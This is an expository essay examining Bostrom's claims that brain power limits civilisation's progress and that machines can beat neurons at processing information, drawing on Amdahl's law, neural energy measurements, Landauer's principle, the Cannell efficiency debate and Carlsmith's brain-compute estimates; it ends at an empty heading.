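# Whether machines can process information more efficiently than brains, and whether human brain power limits the development of civilisation

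## Bostrom's two claims and the terms needed to test them

Brains and computers both process information by taking in signals, transforming them, and sending out other signals that steer a body or a machine. Comparisons between them raise two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether a machine can process information as efficiently as a nervous system, which is a question for physics and engineering. The second is whether the amount of thinking that humans can do determines how fast civilisation develops, which is a question for economics and history.

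The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made both claims in a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009). He wrote that human brain power is "arguably" the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation, and that "in principle" people can build machines that process information as efficiently as biological nervous systems, or more so. The essay was a reply to Edge, a website that in those years put an annual question to scientists and writers, and that had asked what would change everything.

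Bostrom's "arguably" means that someone could make a good case, though he makes only a brief one. His "in principle" means that no law of nature rules out such a machine, which leaves open when anyone will build one and what it will cost. The two claims are independent. Machines could beat brains on every measure of efficiency even if something other than thought limits the development of civilisation. Thought could also be the limit even if machines never become good enough to provide it.

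"Brain power" here means the total thinking capacity of human brains, which depends on how many there are, how able they are, and how well they work together. Bostrom used the phrase about as broadly, as his ways of raising it range from infant nutrition to peer review.

### Necessary or rate-limiting

Bostrom supports his claim about brain power by saying that every invention, theory and philosophical idea has passed through "the birth canal of the human intellect". This is true (or was in 2009), but it shows only that invention would stop without brains. Inventors also need food, and it doesn't follow that more food would lead to more inventions. An input is rate-limiting if a small increase in its present quantity would speed up the process, and Bostrom's argument doesn't show whether this holds for brain power.

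Bostrom's second consideration is that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth. This is somewhat better evidence, since it at least compares different amounts of brain. But the comparison is between species, so it can't show whether a civilisation that already has billions of human brains would develop faster with more of them.

The term itself comes from chemistry. The entry for IUPAC's *rate-controlling step* (1997), in the compendium of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, treats "rate-limiting" as a synonym and gives a definition that carries over well. Take a reaction that proceeds through several steps, with overall rate $v$, and let $k_i$ be the rate constant of step $i$. The control factor of that step is

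$$CF_i = \frac{\partial \ln v}{\partial \ln k_i},$$

or in words, the percentage by which the whole reaction speeds up when that one step becomes one per cent faster and nothing else changes. The rate-limiting step is the one whose control factor is much larger than any other. (A version of Bostrom's essay in Forbes that June, *When Will Computers Be Smarter Than Us?*, has "chief limiting factor" instead, which could also mean a cap on how far civilisation can go. Nothing else in the passage changed in substance, so I would not read much into it.)

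There may be no single dominant step. *Beyond Correlation*, a paper on metabolism in cells, criticises crediting one "rate-limiting" enzyme with the speed of a chemical pathway. In a steady state, the control coefficients of all the enzymes in a pathway add up to one, and several enzymes usually share the control. Bostrom's word "chief" allows for shared control but requires brain power to have the largest share.

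### From the two claims to faster progress

Suppose both claims are true. It still doesn't follow that building machines will speed up civilisation, because the argument needs three further premises.

The machines must also be able to do the thinking that is in short supply, which efficient processing alone doesn't guarantee. Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) estimated when computers would match the brain's raw processing power, then discussed software separately, since a fast computer without the right program is not intelligent.

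The machines must also be cheap enough to run in large numbers, and adding more of them must be useful. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second copy of the same paper adds no value. Extra researchers, human or otherwise, speed up work only to the extent that they can do different useful tasks at the same time and then combine the results, so a million machines are little more use than one on a problem that must be solved step by step.

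Finally, other inputs must not hold the machines back. Laboratories, factories, clinical trials and legal approvals take time and money, and much economic growth comes from sources other than research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about half of productivity growth to capital deepening (more equipment and buildings per worker) and about a tenth to private research and development. But that tenth is a poor measure of brain power's contribution, because most thinking happens outside research departments.

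### Units, and four meanings of "efficient"

A neuron is a nerve cell. It signals through a nerve impulse, a brief reversal of the electrical charge across its membrane. BrainFacts' *Neuron Conversations* says the impulse travels down the cell's long fibre at up to several hundred miles per hour. The fibre ends at a synapse, a junction with another cell, where the impulse releases chemical messengers that cross the gap. A synaptic event is the arrival of one impulse at one synapse, and researchers often treat it as the brain's elementary operation.

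A joule is a unit of energy, roughly what it takes to lift an apple by one metre. A watt is a rate of using energy, one joule per second, so a 100-watt lamp uses 1,000 joules in ten seconds. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers in a computer. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, is easy to confuse with FLOP, but it is a rate like the watt rather than an amount like the joule.

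Modern AI systems use energy in two phases, training and inference. Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Training happens once per model and inference happens at every use, so an energy figure "per answer" depends a good deal on whether it includes a share of the training energy.

Bostrom never defined "efficiently", and the word has at least four senses here:

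- Energy per operation, in joules per synaptic event or per FLOP. A synaptic event and a FLOP are different things, so a comparison needs some rate of exchange between them.
- Energy per completed task, in joules per translated page or working program, at a stated quality.
- Learning efficiency, the amount of skill gained per unit of data or energy spent on learning.
- Speed, the time a task takes. This isn't energy efficiency at all, but it belongs on the list because it is the machine advantage that Bostrom put first, with a figure of a million for artificial against biological neurons.

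A machine can do better than a brain on one of these measures and worse on another. Energy per task is energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations, so a chip that uses a tenth of the brain's energy per operation but needs a hundred times as many operations uses ten times as much energy on the task. A machine that finishes a task in a sixtieth of the time a person takes, while drawing a hundred times the power, uses about 1.7 times the energy. The numbers in both examples are invented to show the arithmetic. A system that uses little energy to answer may also have needed far more text to learn from than any person could read.

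None of the four is the same as price. Whether anyone can afford machines in large numbers depends on the full cost of a completed task, including the hardware. A machine that wastes energy can still cost less than a salary if electricity is cheap enough. So the claim about efficiency could be false for energy use without much weakening the case for faster progress.

### A test for a rate-limiting factor

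Divide the time that a project takes into thinking and everything else. Let $s$ be the share spent thinking, and set the original total to 1. If thinking becomes $k$ times faster, its part shrinks from $s$ to $s/k$. The remaining $1-s$ stays as it was. The new total is $(1-s)+s/k$, and the project as a whole goes faster by a factor of

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}.$$

If $s = 0.6$ and thinking becomes ten times faster, the new time is 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46, which gives a speed-up of about 2.2. If thinking takes no time, the 0.4 remains and the speed-up is 2.5. So the first tenfold increase in thinking speed gives most of the possible gain.

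Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Amdahl (1967), who argued in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* for improving single processors instead of combining many. Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the example of a program that spends 75 per cent of its time in one function. Even if that function became infinitely fast, the program would run at most four times faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents, where $k$ is the number of agents and $1-s$ is the share of the work that still needs human judgement.

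The formula also gives the chemists' control factor. When $k$ rises by one per cent, the speed of the whole rises by $(s/k)/((1-s)+s/k)$ per cent. At the start, when $k = 1$, this is $s$. Thinking is therefore the chief rate-limiting factor when it takes more of the time than any other single input. That can happen with $s$ below one half if the rest of the time is split between, say, laboratory work and waiting for permits. But the control factor falls as thinking speeds up. With $s = 0.6$, it drops from 0.6 to 0.13 once thinking is ten times faster. So Bostrom's claim could be right about 2009 but become wrong later if machine thinking becomes abundant, as he expected.

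Much therefore depends on $s$, and the available figures vary widely. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The projects took 72 months on average, of which cognitive tasks took 52, or 73 per cent by the paper's calculation. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, uses 40 per cent as an illustration and finds that accelerating that part 90-fold makes the work about 65 per cent faster. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 per cent of a project, so accelerating those tasks a hundredfold saves less than 5 per cent of the time.

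| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time | Origin of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | Blekhman, supposition |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | Duraisamy, illustration |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | Worked example above |
| 73% | 2.9 | 3.7 | Hebenstreit and colleagues, eight researchers |

Much of the spread comes from what each author counts as thinking. Blekhman's 5 per cent covers only two activities, while Hebenstreit and colleagues count everything except carrying out the experiments, including ethics approval and publication. They also cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, and another in which reviewers spent about six hours on each review. Most of the 17 weeks was clearly not spent thinking. Some of it may have been spent waiting for busy experts, which is a kind of brain power shortage that cheap machine reviewers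 might relieve. Such reviewers would not shorten the wait for a committee that meets once a month.

Another problem is that the published estimates record how people spend their time now, and none measures the minimum that the work requires. *AI's most important number has never been measured* raises this problem about knowledge work in general.

### When thinking can replace other inputs

The formula assumes that a project needs the same experiments however good the thinking is. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, defended something close to this assumption in late 2008 in "Thinkism", a post on his blog, The Technium. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. He argued that experiments on ageing take calendar time because cells age at their own pace, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing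 new about particles without a collider.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page that accompanies a book on advanced AI, accepts that experiments set some limit but argues that AIs would reach it much later. Better thinkers can find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a faster one, or run many rough tests in parallel. The page's best example is general relativity. Astronomers confirmed the theory by measuring how starlight bent around the Sun during a 1919 eclipse, but it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, so a careful reasoner did not need to wait for the eclipse. The other main example, the Human Genome Project, is weaker than it looks, because researchers kept improving their methods but finished only two years early on a fifteen-year plan.

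On this reply, good thinking also shrinks the $1-s$ in the formula. If it halved the other work in the example with $s = 0.6$, the ceiling would rise from 2.5 to 5. I think the reply needs an estimate of how often a case like Mercury's is available. Somebody had to measure that orbit first, and as DeBardeleben (2026) observes in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, no model has access to a measurement that nobody has made.

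This disagreement is about how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is roughly the percentage by which producers shift the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. When σ is zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions. A bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, so extra wheels alone don't produce another bicycle. When σ is infinite, either input can do the whole job, like electricity from two power stations. If σ is below 1, adding more of the abundant input raises output only to a ceiling set by the scarce one, while if σ is above 1, enough of the abundant input can make up for the shortage. Kelly's cells and colliders are cases of σ near zero between thought and experiment. The Mercury example suggests a higher value, at least in a field with good data that nobody has yet explained.

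## What a nerve signal costs and how far it is from the physical minimum

The human brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the body's power at rest. The energy arrives as glucose, which cells use to make ATP, a small molecule that carries energy to where the cell needs it. Cells lose about half the energy as heat in this conversion. Splitting one ATP molecule gives a cell about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which makes ATP a convenient unit for the energy that a single nerve signal uses.

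### Where the 20 watts go

Neurons use most of the ATP to pump ions, which are electrically charged atoms. A neuron keeps little sodium and a lot of potassium inside, and this imbalance stores energy like a charged battery. When the cell signals, channels in its membrane open and ions flow through without using ATP. Molecular pumps then use one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions they push back out.

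*Contrast polarity-specific mapping improves efficiency of neuronal computation for collision detection*, a study of a large insect neuron that detects approaching objects, shows how to calculate the energy a nerve signal uses. In a simulation of the cell, the image of a looming black object sets off 80,000 synaptic events. Each lets in 0.34 picocoulombs of charge, so about 170 billion ions enter in all. If they were all sodium, the cell's pumps would need 57 billion ATP molecules to expel them, or about 700,000 per synaptic event. The full response to the object would then use about 5 billionths of a joule.

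In 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated how much energy each stage of signalling uses in the grey matter of rodents. They counted the ions that cross the membrane at each stage and converted the counts to ATP. Nerve impulses used 47 per cent of the signalling energy. The currents that the transmitter (the chemical messenger) sets off in the receiving cell used 34 per cent, keeping resting cells charged used 13 per cent, and recycling the transmitter used 3 per cent. These shares exclude upkeep, such as building proteins and membranes, which uses perhaps a quarter of the brain's total energy.

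The least settled part of the brain's energy budget is the split between impulses and synapses. *Contrast polarity-specific mapping improves efficiency of neuronal computation for collision detection* attributes about two thirds of the brain's ATP use to excitatory synapses. This differs from Attwell and Laughlin's estimate partly because researchers later found that mammalian impulses waste less sodium than the two had assumed.

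In 2003, Peter Lennie instead started from the known energy supply of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and calculated how many impulses that supply could support. He estimated that one impulse, with all the synaptic events it sets off, uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules. The supply could therefore support an average of about one impulse per neuron every six seconds, with possibly fewer than 1 per cent of neurons highly active at the same time. Neurons fire far faster than that average when they respond to something, so the brain has enough energy for them only if most of the others stay nearly silent.

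Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the cortex's energy use by purpose. They defined computation as the currents with which a neuron adds up its inputs, and communication as the impulses along its fibre and the release of transmitter at the end. Computation in the cortex used 0.1 watts of ATP and communication used 3.5 watts. The rest of the brain's 20 watts goes on upkeep, other parts of the brain, and heat lost in making ATP. A comparison between a chip and the brain can therefore differ by a factor of 200, depending on whether it uses the 20 watts or the 0.1 watts. The larger figure seems fairer for a whole machine, which also has to move signals around and cool itself.

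### What a bit costs in a blowfly's eye

An energy budget doesn't show how much energy a cell uses per unit of information. To calculate that, experimenters need a cell in which they can measure both energy use and information rate. Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson found one in the eye of the blowfly *Calliphora vicina*, and published their results in 1998.

BioNumbers' *Number of ATP hydrolysed to transmit a bit at a chemical synapse*, an entry in a database of biological measurements, outlines how ATP use per bit was worked out. Researchers put an electrode into single light-sensitive cells in the intact retina. They measured how much light each cell caught by counting "quantum bumps", the small jumps in voltage that single photons cause. They also injected a randomly varying current to measure the membrane's electrical resistance. They used the resistance and voltage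 to calculate the flow of ions, and from that the ATP that the cell's ion pumps must use per second. They calculated the information rate by comparing the cell's response to a flickering light with its noise. Dividing ATP per second by bits per second gives ATP per bit.

The result was about 10⁴ ATP molecules per bit at a chemical synapse, and 10⁶ to 10⁷ per bit for the smoothly varying voltage of a whole light-sensitive cell or of the neuron it signals to. The team put nerve impulses in the same upper range. Laughlin's lecture slides, *Relationships Between Energy Consumption and Information Capacity Illustrated by fly Photoreceptors* (2004), plot energy use per bit against transmission rate, with the synapse at the low end of energy use.

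Much of the difference comes from noise. Quadrupling the number of independent channels a cell averages across quadruples the ion flow but only halves the relative noise, which adds about one bit to each reading. The last bit therefore takes much more energy than the first. For this reason, the 1998 paper concluded that several weak pathways carry information with less energy per bit than a single strong one.

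In *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* (2007), Niven, Anderson and Laughlin made the same measurements in four species of fly. The top rate ranged from about 200 bits per second in a fruit fly to about 1,000 in a large flesh fly. Each cell used about 20 per cent of its maximum power even in the dark, so the energy per bit fell as the light got brighter. But between species, the cells with higher top rates used more energy per bit. The energy needed for a neural bit therefore varies with how fast and how cleanly the cell has to signal, and no one has measured it as well in the human cortex.

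### Landauer's principle

A bit is any physical system with two distinguishable states, 0 and 1. Erasing it means forcing it into state 0 whichever state it was in before, so that two possible pasts lead to the same present. But the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, and distinct states of the world never merge. The lost distinction must survive somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum in 1961:

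$$E \geq kT \ln 2$$

Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Cook (2026) points out in *All you need is Tofolli gates* that the limit holds for any physical form of storage. *Deconfusing Landauer's Principle* sets out to clarify the usual summary, in which the memory loses one bit of entropy and the environment must gain at least as much. This assumes that 0 and 1 were equally likely to begin with. Resetting a bit already known to be 0 need not use any energy.

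For half a century nobody could measure so little heat, until Antoine Bérut and colleagues did so in 2012. Gnomon Chronicles' *Landauer's principle (nonfiction)* traces the collaboration to the École normale supérieure de Lyon and the universities of Augsburg and Kaiserslautern. The team used a focused laser to hold a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimetre across, in either of two neighbouring traps. The bead's position, left or right, represented the bit. To erase it, they lowered the barrier between the traps, nudged the bead towards one side, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's jittery path. Quick erasures gave off more heat than the limit, but as the team lengthened the cycle to tens of seconds, the average heat fell towards $kT \ln 2$ and levelled off there. Other groups confirmed the principle in 2014 with a smaller particle and in 2016 with tiny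 magnets of the kind that store digital data.

### How large the gap is

The fly's synapse can now stand next to the limit:

$$\frac{10^4 \times 8\times 10^{-20}\ \text{J}}{3\times 10^{-21}\ \text{J}} \approx 3\times 10^{5}.$$

So a bit at the synapse takes roughly 300,000 times the energy of the Landauer limit. The signals that use 10⁶ to 10⁷ ATP molecules per bit take 30 million to 300 million times the limit. A single ATP molecule holds enough energy to erase about 27 bits at the limit, so biology could not get very close to it even if each step used only one molecule. Levy and Calvert used a different method and got a factor of 10⁸ for a human neuron's computation. This is within the fly's range, but they defined the neuron's information differently, so the agreement may be partly luck.

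The ratio also compares two different operations, because the fly's neurons transmit bits while Landauer's limit applies to erasing them. Transmission has no comparable minimum, as the dispute below shows. The 300,000 is best read as a measure of how far apart the two energies are. It doesn't mean that a better synapse could do the same job for 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

### Cannell's argument that the brain is near a practical limit

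Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and its hardware on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2022 that machines could not become vastly more efficient than neurons, although a gap of this size suggests they could. He considers $kT \ln 2$ the wrong yardstick and puts the brain within a factor of about ten of the practical limit for a machine of its size and kind. If he is right, chips would have little room left to improve once they matched the brain.

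His argument starts with reliability. Heat flips a bit protected by an energy barrier of height $E_b$ with a probability of about $e^{-E_b/kT}$. A barrier of only $kT \ln 2$ gives a probability of one half, which makes the bit useless. A barrier of 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) gives a probability of around 10⁻¹⁷, which is low enough for a computer. A machine that dissipates the whole barrier energy at each operation uses about 50 times the Landauer limit per bit.

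Cannell then asks what a synapse does. He takes its main job to be multiplication, in which the synapse scales the incoming signal by a stored strength, or weight. It works in analogue form, with a quantity that many ions carry together instead of a string of digits. The random fluctuation in a count of $N$ ions is about $\sqrt{N}$, so the count can represent about $\sqrt{N}$ distinguishable levels. A precision of $\beta$ bits therefore needs

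$$N \approx 2^{2\beta}$$

ions. For 8 bits this is about 65,000, and at a tenth of an electronvolt each the multiplication costs about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, over 300,000 times the Landauer limit.

Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that dissipate one barrier's worth of energy each time they pass a bit along, or about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. He puts the total length of the brain's fibres at a million kilometres and the traffic at about ten bits per second, so the wiring alone needs about one watt. Measured losses in the wires of computer chips are close to his figure per nanometre, which he took as strong support.

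Attwell and Laughlin estimate that releasing one packet of transmitter, together with everything that follows in the receiving cell, uses about 160,000 ATP molecules. This is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 13 times Cannell's minimum for a multiplication. So if he has described what synapses do correctly, his conclusion about them is about right.

### The price of a reliable bit

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil (2023) objects that thermodynamics requires none of this. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of the barrier's energy when it erases the bit, much as a crane can recover energy by lowering a weight instead of dropping it. Only $kT \ln 2$ has to become heat, however reliable the bit is. A synapse's work also doesn't have to be analogue. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally means erasing at most 16 bits,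 so the minimum energy is below 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analogue version needs about 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using any.

| Item | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at body temperature | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| 8-bit digital multiplication, upper bound on the thermodynamic minimum (DaemonicSigil) | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 16 |
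| One ATP molecule | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 27 |
| One reliable bit, with all its energy thrown away (Cannell) | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | about 50 |
| One bit at the blowfly's synapse | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 300,000 |
| 8-bit analogue multiplication (Cannell) | 10⁻¹⁵ | over 300,000 |
| One packet of transmitter, rodent (Attwell and Laughlin) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4 million |
| One bit by nerve impulse or graded voltage | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 30 to 300 million |

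Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which discard the energy of each bit. Practically everyone builds this kind, and brains work this way too. He accepted that he should have said so every time. He also pointed out that a real digital multiplier needs far more than 0.32 electronvolts, because each of its thousands of switches discards energy.

DaemonicSigil is right about the thermodynamics, and Cannell could not fully support the phrase "near the thermodynamic limit". But his figure of about 1 electronvolt per reliable bit holds up as a rule for machines that discard their bits. The 2012 experiment shows why it is hard to do better. The bead got close to $kT \ln 2$ only when a single erasure took tens of seconds, and the laser that held it used vastly more energy than the bead gave off. In theory, a machine could also spread the energy needed for reliability over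 many bits. Erasing 100 bits in one joint operation takes about 50$kT$ for reliability plus 100 times $kT \ln 2$, or about 1.2$kT$ per bit. Whether anyone can build fast, practical hardware that does this, or reversible computers that avoid most erasures, is an engineering question.

### Wires

The argument about wiring held up less well. Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, rejects the model of a wire as a row of tiles, with each bit copied from one tile to the next. In a chip wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole length. No part of the wire holds a different bit from its neighbour, so there is nothing to copy or erase, and Landauer's principle doesn't apply.

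Byrnes explains the losses with ordinary electronics. A wire and the metal around it store charge, and each change of voltage $V$ wastes energy in proportion to $V^2$. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise in the wire. Chip makers use the higher voltage for both because it is much simpler, so they use about 500,000 times as much energy as the wire requires. His formula gives roughly 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit per millimetre for a modern chip, which is at the lower end of Cannell's range, so the match that had impressed Cannell has another explanation. Byrnes thinks lowering the voltage in commercial chips would be very hard, but he knows of no physical law against it.

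Commercial coaxial cable is also a counterexample. In 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered money for good technical criticism of Cannell's post in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. A participant, spxtr, calculated the losses in 100 metres of the cable. If one watt of signal goes in, 94 milliwatts come out and the rest turns into heat. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, the cable can carry about 160 billion bits per second. The heat is therefore about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of even the lower end of Cannell's range.

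In the comments on Byrnes's post, Cannell called the word "fundamental" regrettable and restated his claim as a trade-off, in which a wire can use less energy if it is thicker or slower. The coaxial cable fits this trade-off because it is a couple of centimetres thick. Cannell also observed that nerve fibres and chip wires lose similar amounts of energy per bit per unit of distance. Evolution and engineers reached this level separately, using different materials, which he took as a sign of a real barrier. But figures in the same comment weaken the case for a firm limit. He gave about 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre for nerve fibres with an insulating sheath, a twentieth of what he calculated for a reliable wire. He also allowed that carbon nanotubes might do a thousand times better than copper.

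Another commenter read the engineering papers from which Cannell took the tiles, and interprets the energy per tile as the energy needed to copy a switch's output to about four other switches in a very dense chip. For long wires, the same papers use the formula that Byrnes uses.

Four critics, including Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and spxtr, received 150 dollars each, with some of the money coming from Cannell himself. The organiser had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* he wrote that the tile model was "likely invalid". He said he was judging as a layman, so the coaxial cable is better evidence against the model than his verdict. The tiles describe a nerve fibre better than they describe a wire, because each stretch of active membrane fires afresh and uses its own energy for pumping. That explains why the brain uses so much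 energy to communicate, but it doesn't show that communication requires that much.

### What a synapse has to compute

The synapse estimate assumes that 8-bit multiplication correctly describes what a synapse does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had claimed that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the limit. In the prize thread, he asked how a synapse could be near maximum efficiency when it releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules for one signal, lets in thousands of ions, and then pumps everything back.

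Cannell replied that besides passing on a yes or a no, a synapse stores a weight, applies it to the signal, and adjusts it as the animal learns. Artificial neural networks do the same, and he argued from experience with them that each weight needs about 8 bits, because learning adds up many small, noisy corrections. He estimated that a digital circuit doing all this would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more and use more energy than the synapse. Yudkowsky was not convinced that this made the 10,000 molecules necessary.

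Cannell's formula does give a reason for using large numbers of molecules. With 10,000 molecules, the random variation is about 1 per cent, which gives between six and seven bits of precision, while 100 molecules would give only three. But at many synapses in the cortex, an arriving impulse often releases no transmitter. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that only one impulse in four releases any. Such a synapse can't perform an 8-bit multiplication at every event, even if its average strength over many events is precise to 8 bits. So the energy used per event probably gives less precision than Cannell supposed.

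Other participants questioned the method of counting. One wrote that a physicist might need 10¹⁵ operations per second to simulate a box of gas, but nobody would say that the gas performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Similarly, a multiplication may be a good model of a synapse even if thinking doesn't require the synapse to perform one. Engineers can often delete a large part of an artificial network without much change in what it does, and the same might be true of a brain. Cannell answered that this applies equally to a student's wasteful program on a graphics chip, and people still count the chip's operations in full. A comment under *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* explains why the two cases differ. A rating of a million FLOP/s means that the user can supply any million pairs of numbers each second and get back a million correct results, whereas a count of synaptic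 events carries no such guarantee.

Cannell's claim therefore holds for a machine that must perform one 8-bit analogue multiplication per synaptic event and that discards its energy as brains and ordinary chips do. Such a machine can't use much less energy than a synapse. A machine that reaches the same results in fewer or cruder steps isn't bound by this limit, and neither the fly experiments nor Landauer's principle shows how many steps the results require. Even an inefficient machine can cost less to run than a worker's salary. One participant in the prize thread pointed out that a system with human-level performance and a thousand times the brain's power consumption would cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. At 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour, its 20 kilowatts would cost three dollars an hour.

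## How much computing power would match a human brain

To compare chips with brains, most authors estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does. Their estimates range from 10¹² to 10⁴³, depending on how much of the biology they think the computer has to copy. The highest estimate is for simulating individual molecules, which is far more detail than most experts think necessary.

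*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2020) narrowed this range for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can do, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week, assuming the right software already existed. He used four methods and gave the most weight to counting synaptic events.

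### Counting synaptic events

What happens inside a neuron affects thought only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A computer that reproduced the signals could therefore ignore most of the chemistry. Carlsmith starts from the number of signals:

$$10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}\ \text{synapses} \times 0.1\text{ to }1\ \text{impulses per second} = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{15}\ \text{synaptic events per second}$$

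He then allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each event, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Many older estimates used a much higher impulse rate. In 1998, Bostrom assumed 100 impulses per second and arrived at 10¹⁷ operations per second. Lennie's energy budget rules out such a high rate because, by his calculation, an average of 1.8 impulses per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 per second would take more than the whole body uses. With Carlsmith's rates, Bostrom's formula would give 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

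The number of FLOP per event is much less certain. In the simplest model, an impulse raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell by a fixed amount, the synapse's weight, which takes one addition. Cannell counted a multiplication instead, but this only multiplies the weight by 1 or 0, because an impulse either arrives or doesn't. The upper figure of 100 covers a more detailed model by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who allowed 40 FLOP for the way the current at a synapse rises and fades. The rest is a margin for anything else that might matter, and no measurement supports its size.

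A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to a million FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons. The low end is enough for a crude threshold rule, and the high end is enough for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the ion currents through a cell's membrane. This again gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks learning fits into the same range, partly because many of the changes it involves are slow. He expects the brain's other signals, such as diffusing chemicals and electric fields, to add little because they are mostly slower, less precise or rarer. The matching ranges don't confirm one another, because he started from one FLOP per synaptic event and then checked that a margin of 100 would cover the alternatives.

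### Scaling up from the eye, and two other methods

Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), also outlines his other methods. One scales up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer doing 10⁹ calculations per second could replace the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, if the retina's job is to detect edges and motion. The whole brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger, depending on whether it is measured by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changing light. Artificial networks that predict the firing of real retinal cells need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina, and the same scaling gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

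Another estimate compares the visual cortex with an image-recognition network, EfficientNet-B2, which classifies a picture with 10⁹ FLOP. People recognise about ten images per second, so matching that rate would take 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that this kind of classification occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain, and that fully human performance would take 100 times as much computing. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls these assumptions "very made-up", and his other choices give results as low as 10¹³ or as high as 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

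The brain's energy budget of about 20 watts gives a rough ceiling on the computing power needed to match it. On that power, an ideal computer at the Landauer limit could do about 7 × 10²¹ operations per second if each operation erased one bit, or about 10²¹ if each used 8-bit numbers. Matching the brain could in theory require more FLOP/s than this, because the brain need not work by anything like chip arithmetic. Carlsmith thinks this unlikely, partly because several experts were confident that the requirement is far lower.

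The remaining method estimates computing power from how fast the brain moves information around. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain does this no better than Nvidia's V100, a chip that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. One standard test rates supercomputers by how many steps per second they take through a network, and AI Impacts, a research group, treated synaptic events as such steps. Leading supercomputers have 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second. At that ratio, matching the brain would take 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith had not checked either.

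### Enough, but not equivalent

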